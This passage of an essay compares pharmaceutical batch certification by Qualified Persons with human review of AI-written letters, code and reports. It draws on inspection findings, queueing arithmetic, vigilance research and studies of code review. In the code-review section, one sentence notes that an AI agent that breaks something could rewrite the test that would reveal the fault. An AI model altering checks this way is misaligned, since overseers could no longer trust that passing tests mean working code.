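Inspectors' findings show some of the errors that get past a QP. The MHRA carried out 324 inspections in 2016 and published examples of what it found. At a company that supplies medical oxygen, neither the quality controller nor the QP noticed that a recorded oxygen content was outside the specification. Staff found the result only when preparing the periodic product review, and then blamed human error without checking whether that was the cause. At another company, stored medicines had repeatedly failed their tests, some of them before the expiry date, and the QPs had not formally assessed whether to keep certifying new batches.

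Other QPs lacked the documents they needed. One British company had no information about the marketing authorisation of a product it was releasing. *IMP Discussion Group* (Campbell, Jegorow and Heelan, 2026) lists similar findings by Irish inspectors about medicines for clinical trials. In one case, a company approved a bulk product in July 2020 under version 2 of the trial medicine's dossier. The QP certified the finished product in August 2022, when version 10 applied, but nobody had compared the two versions.

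Certification also catches errors. In one example the MHRA published for 2015, someone noticed at QP certification that cartons had been printed with the wrong marketing authorisation number.

The periodic review gave the oxygen company a second chance to notice the result. The consultant Mukesh Patel pointed out in a talk, reported by PharmaSource (2026), that a QP certifying a batch may not immediately see a similar batch certified three months earlier. But periodic reviews are easy to postpone when people are busy. MHRA inspectors described one case where nine reviews were more than six months overdue.

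None of this gives an error rate, because the inspectors do not say how many batches QPs certified correctly. UK inspectors cited Annex 16 more often than all but three other annexes in 2018 and 2019, according to Bioprocess Online (2021), but many of its rules concern imports and paperwork. The examples don't include the number of batches the QP had to certify that week. No published data link QPs' workload to the defects they miss, so evidence about overload has to come from other jobs.

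### How many reviewers an office needs

The number of reviewers an office needs is simple to calculate:

reviewers needed = outputs per day × minutes per output ÷ minutes of reading per reviewer per day

Suppose a second office has an AI system that writes 10,000 short letters a day, and checking one properly takes five minutes. Reviewers also have meetings, breaks and questions from colleagues, so they read for six hours a day, or 360 minutes. The office needs about 139 reviewers (10,000 × 5 ÷ 360), each reading 72 letters a day. With five reviewers instead, each has to approve 2,000 letters a day, at 10.8 seconds per letter.

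(The first office's ten reviewers managed 400 letters a day only because they read for eight hours without a pause. At six hours they would manage 300.)

If reviewers flag 4% of the letters and spend another 20 minutes on each, the office needs about 22 people on top of the 139, or 161 in total. If staff are away one working day in eight, it has to employ about 184 people to have 161 at work. A second reader for every letter would roughly double the reading.

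The number of reviewers needed depends on the assumption that a basic reading takes five minutes. A manager who assumes two minutes will calculate that 56 reviewers are enough for the basic reading, and may not discover the mistake for months, because hurried approvals look the same in the records as careful ones. The office can use its tests with planted errors to measure how long a reading needs to take.

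### Why queues grow before everyone is busy

An office with just enough reviewers for an average day would still have long queues, because letters arrive unevenly and some take 15 minutes to check. Reviewers can't save the idle time from a quiet hour for the next rush. When a queue forms in a busy hour, they can shorten it only in the time that new letters leave free. That is 20% of their time if new letters take up 80% of it, but only 1% if new letters take up 99%.

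For one reviewer, if letters arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the standard formula from queueing theory is:

average wait = average reading time × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With a reading time of five minutes, the long-run average waits are:

| Share of time busy | Wait with one reviewer | Wait with ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
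| 90% | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 48 minutes |

Sharing a queue greatly shortens the wait, because one difficult letter no longer holds up everything behind it. But the wait still rises about sixfold when ten reviewers go from 95% busy to 99%. A factory with one QP is like the single reviewer, and a batch may wait for weeks even though the work takes days.

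When more letters arrive than the team can read, the queue keeps growing, so it has no average length. The 139 reviewers can read 10,008 letters a day. If the volume rises by 5%, they fall almost 500 letters further behind every day, and after four weeks they are about a full day behind. To keep its reviewers no more than 80% busy, the office would need 174 for the basic reading alone. This would look wasteful, since a fifth of their paid reading time would go unused. Managers who object to the cost, or to the queue, will be tempted to ask reviewers to read faster.

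### Reading faster, and looking for something rare

In an American experiment, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, had five radiologists report on scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. The share of reports with a major miss rose from 10% to about 27%. Five radiologists are too few for a precise estimate, but they were experts doing a version of their real job, and they were going only twice as fast, while the five letter reviewers would have to go almost 28 times as fast.

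Attention can also fade when the pace of work stays constant. During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Servicemen watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank dial. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the men had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

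Reading a letter is more interesting than watching a pointer, so a reviewer's attention may last longer. Rare faults are a greater worry for the office, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a simple imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner.

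Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared once volunteers could take back their last answer. Wolfe's group then found that with harder pictures, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button on the approval screen is cheap to add and may help, but not when the reviewer never noticed the invented refund.

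If 1% of letters are faulty, a reviewer who reads 72 a day will see a faulty one about every day and a half. If 0.1% are faulty, the reviewer will see one about every 14 working days. An office could easily get a misleading result if it tested reviewers on a set in which half the letters contain errors. If the volunteers' results applied to letters, reviewers would catch 93% of errors in the test but 70% at work. The office would underestimate the number of bad letters it sends, because it would correct the error counts from its samples using 93% instead of 70%.

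Inspectors make errors even when they check every item under good conditions. Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories tested 82 inspectors from American nuclear weapons plants on precision-made parts. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) reports that they rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. Reviewers with the same accuracy, checking 10,000 letters of which 100 were bad, would catch 85 of the bad letters and reject 3,465 good ones.

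### Whether this happens at work

Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care whether they find a tool in a picture, so it matters whether professionals do better at their real jobs. Breast cancer screening can help answer this, because cancer is rare among the women screened and hospitals can learn later which cancers the person reading the mammogram missed.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of an American hospital, spread over several months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity therefore seems to make even experts miss more cancers in a realistic setting.

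The decline in attention over time is less well supported outside the laboratory. In England two people read each mammogram, usually working through the pile in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the same woman's images. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) reports a trial with almost 1.2 million women in which some second readers went in reverse order. This should have caught more cancers if attention faded, but it made no difference, and the readers did not become worse at detecting cancer as they went through a pile. However, the piles were short, averaging about 35 women, and the readers could stop for a break.

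Tarek Hanna and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.9 million scans and X-rays in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* and found that radiologists' errors were associated with longer shifts and higher volumes. The data come from real work, but the busiest shifts may also have had harder cases, so volume may not explain all of the difference.

Reviewers can also have too little work. England's breast screening programme requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, because people who seldom do a task don't stay good at it. An office that gave a hundred employees four letters each to review per day would avoid overloading them, but they might still review the letters poorly.

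### Second readers

A quality controller and a QP both missed the same recorded result for the oxygen batch. Companies often add a second check after a mistake, but the evidence that this helps depends heavily on how people carry out the check.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Amanda Douglass and colleagues gave nurses medicines to administer in a simulated emergency and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. Every pair of nurses who checked together noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the nurses who checked alone. The wrong dose was harder to catch, and only 33% of the pairs and 9% of the single nurses noticed it.

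On hospital wards, the second check often becomes a formality. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital (*Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 got an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect. When that happened, errors were no less common than when nurses skipped the check or did only part of it.

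If the office uses second readers, its software should therefore hide the first reader's verdict until the second has decided. Reading all 10,000 letters twice would take about 278 reviewers, so it makes sense to reserve second readers for letters that could do serious harm. The second reader also shouldn't know that someone else has approved the letter, though in an office where every injury letter gets two readers, reviewers will soon work that out.

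### Breaks, planted errors and limits

Mackworth found that when the men alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance stayed at its starting level. Under EU aviation security rules, airport staff normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten. That pattern would leave letter reviewers five hours and 20 minutes of reading in an eight-hour day. Each would check 64 letters instead of 72, and the office would need 157 reviewers instead of 139. The mammogram trial suggests that shorter breaks might be enough, so an office should try the cheaper 72-letter schedule first and measure the result.

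Airports also plant errors, using software that projects pictures of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices and tells the screener straight away. This measures performance during ordinary work and makes threats less rare. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. If the office plants four bad letters among each reviewer's 72, the share of bad letters rises from 1% to about 6.5%, and the planted letters take up 20 minutes of the reviewer's day.

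People who expect to find errors also reject more good letters. How much airport screening has improved is unclear, because real bombs are too rare to count and planted pictures show only whether screeners spot the weapons in the picture library. The office would have to keep writing new errors, including omissions, and make sure its software never sent a customer a letter containing one.

The EU's rules for sterile medicines already use these remedies for the staff who look for particles in filled vials. These staff must pass a test at least once a year, using vials with known defects, and the test must take account of fatigue and the speed of the line. They must also have frequent breaks. Annex 16 has no such test for the QP who reads the batch records.

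Legal limits on workload are unusual, but the United States limits how many cervical smears a laboratory technician may screen. In 1987 newspapers reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and that some of these technicians rushed and missed cancers. Under the rules that followed a 1988 law, a technician may examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. A technician who examines 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each, close to the office's five minutes a letter. Laboratories may not use 100 as a performance target. They must set a maximum below 100 for each technician based on performance, reconsider it every six months and have someone re-examine at least 10% of the cases that the technicians judged normal.

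These rules make a good model for letter reviewers because they adjust the limit to the person and test whether it works. Laboratories had to adopt the other reforms at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how many more cancers technicians would have missed without the limit. The same number would also be difficult to apply to QPs, because one batch record may be routine and the next may contain three deviations.

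### Sworn statements at one a minute

In the American "robo-signing" scandal of 2010, people signed documents too quickly to check them. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. It can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement in which a named person confirms facts such as the amount owed.

Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, a company that managed home loans. When borrowers' lawyers questioned him under oath, Stephan said he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute for someone working full time. The affidavits stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts. He checked some of the figures but did not read the rest of each affidavit. He also signed without a notary present, although the notary's stamp indicated otherwise. In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and several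 large banks soon halted foreclosures.

Most of the debts were real. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, though a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was legally protected as a serving soldier. This helps explain how the practice lasted. When nearly every statement is true, an unread affidavit usually leads to the same result as a carefully checked one, so nobody has much reason to look. Reading the files could still have protected the few families who should have kept their houses.

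Stephan swore in his affidavits that he had personal knowledge, whereas a QP certifying a batch may rely on other people's checks, and everyone who uses the certificate knows it. If an office wants supervisors to answer for letters they haven't read, the form they sign should describe what they did check, such as the results of that day's sample. If the form instead has a box marked "I have reviewed this letter", each of the five reviewers could end up making 2,000 false statements a day.

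Employees at DocX, a contractor that prepared mortgage documents, signed in one another's names, and the company produced more than a million fraudulently signed documents. In 2013 a federal court sentenced its former president, Lorraine Brown, to five years in prison.

In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required sworn statements to be based on a review of reliable evidence. The companies also had to employ enough people, give them reasonable time to verify what they signed, and regularly check samples of the signed documents. They could no longer pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged them to rush.

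## Medicines made one patient at a time

Jeffrey Stephan signed a separate affidavit for every borrower, whereas a QP usually signs once for thousands of packs. The QP loses that advantage with some newer medicines, because the batch is one treatment for one patient, and has to certify every output, as many people expect of a person who reviews AI work.

### A batch of one

The best-known examples are CAR-T therapies, which treat some blood cancers. A hospital collects white blood cells from the patient and sends them to a factory. Technicians there add a gene that helps the cells recognise the cancer, then grow the cells for several days and usually freeze them for the journey back. The hospital then infuses them into the same patient.

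The 300,000 paracetamol tablets come from the same blend of powder, but two patients' cells share only the manufacturing process. One patient may have had more chemotherapy than the other, so that patient's cells grow slowly or many of them die. Each patient's cells are therefore a separate batch, with its own batch record, test results and deviations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice specific to Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products* (2017), which cover cell, gene and tissue therapies, require a QP to certify each of these batches. They list 14 checks, which the QP may delegate, including one with no equivalent for tablets, which is to verify that the cells came from the patient who will receive them.

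Testing is also harder, because cells used up in the laboratory can't be given to the patient. A factory normally keeps enough of each batch to run all the tests at least twice, plus one complete pack. With a patient's own cells there may not be enough to spare, so the European Commission accepts a photograph of the label in place of the pack.

The company still has to validate the process, as it would for tablets, but because cells vary, it only has to show that the results stay within the approved range. If patients' cells are scarce, it can do some of this work with cells from healthy donors, after considering how well they represent patients' cells. Healthy cells may grow more easily, just as test letters that staff invent may be easier to answer than real ones. When several products share manufacturing steps, the company may need to validate only the new steps. Similarly, an office could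 test the part of its AI system that looks up refunds and rely on the result for several kinds of letter.

The guidelines also cover automated machines that make these therapies. Automation may make some of the other rules easier to meet, but a QP must still certify each batch.

### How long patients wait

In trials, the first two CAR-T therapies took weeks to reach patients. In *Tisagenlecleucel in Children and Young Adults with B-Cell Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (2018), Shannon Maude and colleagues reported a median wait of 45 days from enrolment to infusion for Novartis's Kymriah. Of the 92 patients enrolled, seven died before receiving the cells, and problems with the product prevented treatment for another seven. Sattva Neelapu and colleagues tested a rival product, Yescarta, in *Axicabtagene Ciloleucel CAR T-Cell Therapy in Refractory Large B-Cell Lymphoma* (2017). The median time from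 collecting the cells to delivering the product to the hospital was 17 days, and the company made a product for 110 of 111 patients.

These two waits cover different stages, so they can't be used to compare the companies' speed. Neither figure separates quality review from growing, testing and shipping the cells. But if a laboratory started the usual 14-day sterility test only when the cells were ready, the test would take up most of a 17-day schedule. Some of the delay that people blame on release may therefore be laboratory time, which hiring more QPs would not shorten.

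Panda International's *Why QA and QP Capacity Is Becoming the Hidden Bottleneck* claims that a shortage of QPs directly limits how much of these therapies companies can release. The article reports 2,125 active trials of cell and gene therapies worldwide but gives no release times or queue lengths, and the company makes money by recruiting QPs. Its claim that experience with one kind of product doesn't prepare someone for another is more plausible. The European Commission likewise expects QPs for these therapies to have relevant training and experience, including in cell biology, so a company can't use a QP who has only worked on tablets without further preparation.

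### Releasing before all the results are in

Some cell therapies don't last long enough for the laboratory to finish every test, so the European Commission allows companies to release them in stages. First, someone the company has designated reviews the batch record and the results available so far. The Qualified Person (QP) uses this review to give an initial certification, and the hospital can then treat the patient. When the remaining results arrive, the QP decides whether to give the final certification.

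A bad result may arrive after the infusion, too late to recall the product. The company therefore needs a written procedure that includes contacting the doctors, and a plan for patients who have already received it.

Makers of radioactive medicines (radiopharmaceuticals) have worked this way for longer. Many cancer scans use fluorine-18, which loses half its radioactivity every 110 minutes, so only a sixty-fourth is left after 11 hours. One batch may serve several patients, but there isn't time to finish a sterility test before it is used.

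The European Commission's *Manufacture of Radiopharmaceuticals* (2008) lets the company send a short-lived radiopharmaceutical to the hospital under quarantine once a designated person has checked the batch record. The laboratory can finish its quick tests while the product is in transit. If some results won't be ready before the hospital needs the product, the QP gives conditional certification before use and final certification once all the results are in. For products that stay radioactive for a long time, the laboratory must finish testing before release.

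The text is not entirely clear about what must happen before a patient receives the product. One paragraph allows use before all the chemical and microbiological tests are complete. Another says the hospital should not give the product to anyone until a designated person has assessed satisfactory test results. The two are compatible if the second means only the tests that can be done in time. According to EMA's *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 3* (2025), regulators plan to clarify the procedure, including how failed tests and deviations should affect release. They expect to publish a draft in September 2027 and endorse the final version in November 2028.

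Staged release also depends on the people at each site following the same procedure. According to GMP Publishing, an EMA report found that standards differ between countries, especially in small-scale production of radiopharmaceuticals, and that GMP compliance varies as a result.

An office could handle refund letters in two stages. Software would confirm the amount and send the letter, and a reviewer would read it the next day and telephone the customer if it was wrong. The first approval should list the remaining checks so that nobody mistakes it for the second. This would work poorly for safety advice, because the customer might follow it before the reviewer saw it. The office would also have less reason than the hospital to release early. Regulators allow early release because waiting would ruin the medicine, but most letters are just as useful a day later.

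### When the only dose fails its tests

A company can destroy a batch of tablets that fails its specification and make another. But a patient with advanced lymphoma may be too ill to wait for a second batch of cells, or to have more cells collected.

Some batches of Novartis's Kymriah missed the specification because patients' cells vary and too many of the cells were inactive. Some doctors still wanted these batches because they judged a substandard product better than no treatment. After consulting the FDA, Novartis supplied the doses free of charge under a compassionate use programme, according to ECA Academy's *How to handle possibly lifesaving OOS batches of ATMP*.

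European rules allow the use of an out-of-specification batch only in exceptional cases, when a patient would otherwise face an immediate and significant hazard. According to EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of out-of-specification batches* (2026), the company immediately tells the treating doctor about the failure and evaluates the risks. The doctor weighs these risks against the patient's condition and may then request the product. Within 48 hours of supplying it, the company should inform the authority that supervises the manufacturing site.

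The QP can't certify the batch, but must still ensure that staff have carried out the usual checks. The doctor can therefore use the product without anyone having to falsely state that it passed.

Every six months, the company sends EMA a comparison of the failed batches it supplied and the batches that met the specification. If the share of failures is rising, the process may be getting worse, or the specification may be unsuitable. The European Commission acknowledges that the cause of a failure may be the patient's own cells rather than a mistake at the factory, but someone still has to investigate each failure.

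This arrangement would help a reviewer who finds a fault in urgent hospital discharge instructions written by AI. The reviewer could refuse to approve the instructions but tell the patient's doctor exactly what was wrong, and the doctor could decide whether to use them. The hospital would record each case as an exception and count the exceptions regularly. If there were 200 a month, it would need to fix the AI system.

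EMA also stresses that the documents given to the patient can't transfer any responsibility to them or relieve the company of its own. Many organisations label AI-written text with a warning that it may contain mistakes. By EMA's standard, such a warning would inform the reader but leave the organisation just as responsible for the text.

### Making medicines beside the patient

Some treatments stay usable for only hours or minutes, so a company has to make them at or near the bedside. As demand grows, it has to add manufacturing sites rather than build one bigger factory and ship the product. The MHRA calls this "scale out rather than scale up" and notes that there will probably be no time for laboratory tests and QP certification before the patient needs the product.

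The UK Government's *The Human Medicines (Amendment) (Modular Manufacture and Point of Care) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 23 July 2025. They cover medicines made at the "point of care", which can include the patient's home, and medicines made in movable factory units.

A control site supervises all the other sites, and it is the only location named on the manufacturing licence. The company lists the other sites in master files, one for each product. It can add a site without applying to change its licence, though it must send the regulator an update every year. The regulator can suspend one site without closing the rest, and the company can't reopen a suspended site just by editing the file.

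At the bedside, a designated person decides whether the patient can have the product. Under MHRA's *Decentralised manufacture*, this person acts on the QP's behalf and checks the record, the critical process measurements and any test results available. They must not have helped make the product, and they should have no conflict of interest. For example, they should not be responsible for the patient's care, because wanting to treat the patient could sway their decision.

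The QP reviews the full record afterwards, as soon as all the data are available. If the product does not meet the requirements, the company must treat the case as a recall, even though the patient has already had the treatment. Movable factory units get no such exception, and their QP must certify each batch before anyone distributes or uses it.

For these products, the regulations also let the QP fulfil their duty by ensuring that "each product", rather than each batch, has been properly made and checked. The QP's register must show which site made the product. The label normally carries the patient's name and a unique patient identifier, although products used immediately after manufacture are exempt from some labelling rules. MHRA also expects the QP to help decide when to open and close sites and to assess the competence of the designated people. MHRA's inspectors also use a kind of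 sampling, since they visit the control site and consider visiting a representative selection of the others.

Britain's health secretary in 2025, Wes Streeting, predicted that patients could get some treatments back within days instead of months, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. Less than two months after the rules took effect, the MHRA (2025) said it was starting to put them into practice.

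The EU has allowed a version of this for cell and gene therapies since its 2017 guidelines. A central site in the EU audits the local sites, and its QP may certify batches using information from trained local staff. The local sites must report any deviation to the central site immediately. In April 2026, Brendan Cuddy of EMA's inspectors' group listed questions and answers on decentralised manufacturing among the guidance planned for that year, according to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*.

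### Why companies can afford to check each one

The cell therapy Kymriah had a list price of $475,000 at its American launch in 2017. If the QP and other quality staff spent 20 hours on one patient's batch at $100 an hour, their work would cost $2,000, or about 0.4% of the price. Suppose instead that an AI system writes a letter for two cents and a reviewer who earns $30 an hour takes 12 minutes to check it. The check would cost $6, 300 times as much as the letter, and would cancel most of the savings from using AI.

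The work of certification also grows with every patient, whereas a tablet factory can make bigger batches without needing more certificates. Certifying each product has been possible partly because few patients receive these therapies and each product takes a lot of work to make.

The UK regulator also limits who can use the bedside rules. A product qualifies only if the company can't make it anywhere else, for reasons such as a short shelf life. MHRA's *Decentralised Manufacture* explains that the legal tests are meant to restrict decentralised manufacture to essential use. A company therefore can't postpone the QP's review just because that would be cheaper.

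The QP can supervise distant sites because each master file covers one product, every site is on a list, and the records link each product to a site and a patient. New sites need equipment and trained staff, so the QP has time to check whether they are ready. By contrast, an office can give an AI system to a hundred departments in an afternoon, and employees may start using it for new tasks without telling anyone.

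A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge instructions could recreate some of these conditions. A central team would approve one version of the system for one group of patients, such as those recovering from a hip replacement, and keep a list of the wards allowed to use it. On each ward, a trained person would confirm the patient's identity, compare the medicines with the patient's record and read the draft. Checking 15 patients a day at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours. A named doctor in the central team would review the records later and could suspend a ward that was making mistakes. If wards could add new groups of patients freely, that doctor would soon be responsible for uses that nobody had tested.

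## Human review of AI text, code and decisions in volume

Most organisations that use AI can't spend as much on checking each output as a cell therapy maker can. Software companies offer the best evidence of how well people review work in volume, because their systems record who reviewed each code change and when.

### Code changes at one company

Programmers normally submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged. Ten months later the developers had nearly reached that goal, and the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

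The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to every 100 changes the company used to make gives roughly these numbers:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
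|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. AI tools reviewed much of what people did not, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target counted merged changes, so it reflected the gain in speed but not the fall in human review.

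The researchers found little sign of damage. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat, when it should have risen if reviewers had let through many more bad changes. Perhaps the AI tools caught what people no longer did, or the silent approvals had never caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear, since a badly written change can stay in place for years before it causes trouble.

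### Evidence from other software teams

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports worse results. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used data from 22,000 developers to compare the quarters when each team used AI least and most. In the quarters of heaviest use, the average code change was 51.3% larger, and the median time in review, including time when nobody was reading, was more than five times as long. Teams merged 31.3% more changes without any review, and incidents per change rose by 242.7%.

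The incident figure is hard to reconcile with two others in the report, a 57.9% rise in monthly incidents and a 16.2% rise in changes merged per developer. If the number of developers stayed the same, those two figures would mean about 36% more incidents per change. The figures may come from different sets of companies, because Faros reported any measure for which at least six companies had data. The report is better evidence that reviewers are struggling to keep up than of how much harm this causes.

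Reviewers may also change with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest reviews to the latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

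The paper suggests that reviewers had got used to approving. But comments would also fall if the agents' code had improved, because reviewers comment when they find something wrong. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. Planting known errors would help to settle this, as it does for airport screeners.

Some projects seem to choose which changes to leave unread. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), public projects review agents' changes less often than people's, though the gap has been narrowing. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping tests is risky even though customers never use them, because an agent that breaks something can also rewrite the test that would have revealed it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, therefore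 advises reading changes to tests more carefully than the code itself.

Evidence is mixed on whether each AI-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

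*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a code change at Google so large that no single reviewer could grasp it. Boonstra also saw approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when people have to approve many requests. Every change on the team now comes with an AI-written guide to what it alters and what might break. The guide could direct reviewers to the parts that need checking, or away from a problem the AI missed. Boonstra reports no measurements of whether it helps.

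### Whether Amazon added senior sign-off

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had just had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers checking out. The Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a run of incidents, and a later version without that reference.

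Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the sign-off rule and the company's denial. The rule is disputed, so it would be wrong to cite Amazon as a company that adopted senior sign-off after AI failures.

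Amazon does acknowledge a narrower measure. After a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the systems customers use), according to the technology news site The Stack. Amazon blamed the disruption on an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than on AI.

If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented it, because the AI's output was advice. The engineer who read the advice was already a human check, and a second engineer could have caught the error only by knowing that the wiki was out of date.

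### Professionals who made strong drafts worse

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at Yale with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report, alone or with one of 13 AI models. The average task took about 26 minutes. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven, and a grade of at least five doubled the participant's $15 payment.

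For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the graders mark answers the models produced alone. These grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The weakest models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7, and the strongest between about 5 and 6. People without AI averaged 3.52.

The work of people using AI averaged about 4.3 for quality, whichever model they had. People with weak models improved on what the model could do alone, but those with the strongest models produced worse work than the model did by itself. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took per task by about 8%.

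The participants in this trial used a chatbot however they liked rather than reviewing a finished answer, so the result is not a test of human review. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, or described it badly. The trial therefore can't distinguish participants who spoiled a good answer from those who never got one.

Laziness doesn't explain it well either. Many participants with a strong model could have doubled their pay by submitting its complete answer unchanged. Either they never saw such an answer or they didn't recognise that it was better than their own version. The second possibility is worrying for an office with a strong model, because its reviewers may be editing good letters into mediocre ones. The office could check by having someone grade a random sample of letters before and after review, without knowing which version is which.

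Reviewers' edits may also depend on how a text reads and who they think wrote it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Majumder and Lee (2025) ran a randomised trial in which researchers edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. When they weren't told who had written an abstract, the researchers changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones, often because the AI-written ones seemed more readable. This may have been sensible, since the AI-written abstracts needed little revision to become about as acceptable as the human-written ones. But readability is weak evidence that an abstract reports the right result.

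### Expert reviewers with too much to read

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, describes how AI lets people with no expertise in a subject produce reports that look expert. A colleague using AI can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. The expert who has to approve it then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. The writer of a report used to do about 80% of the work, but now the reviewer does more than 80%.

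Suppose the expert needs three minutes a page, or two and a half hours for the report. A colleague who produced a report that long every half hour for six hours would create 30 hours of reading, a day's work for five reviewers reading six hours each.

Tate and Yang say reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. Some burn out and resign, and the junior colleagues who replace them may trust the AI more and sign faster. The account is based on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. It gives no sample size or count of missed errors, so we can't tell from it how common any of this is.

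Patent offices provide better evidence of what reviewers do with less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Although they have more experience by then, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

The pressure on such offices may be growing. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In Naito's model, adding staff also helps only briefly when work grows at a steady percentage. If the load rises by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind.

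### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Many lawyers have still signed documents that cite court decisions an AI system made up.

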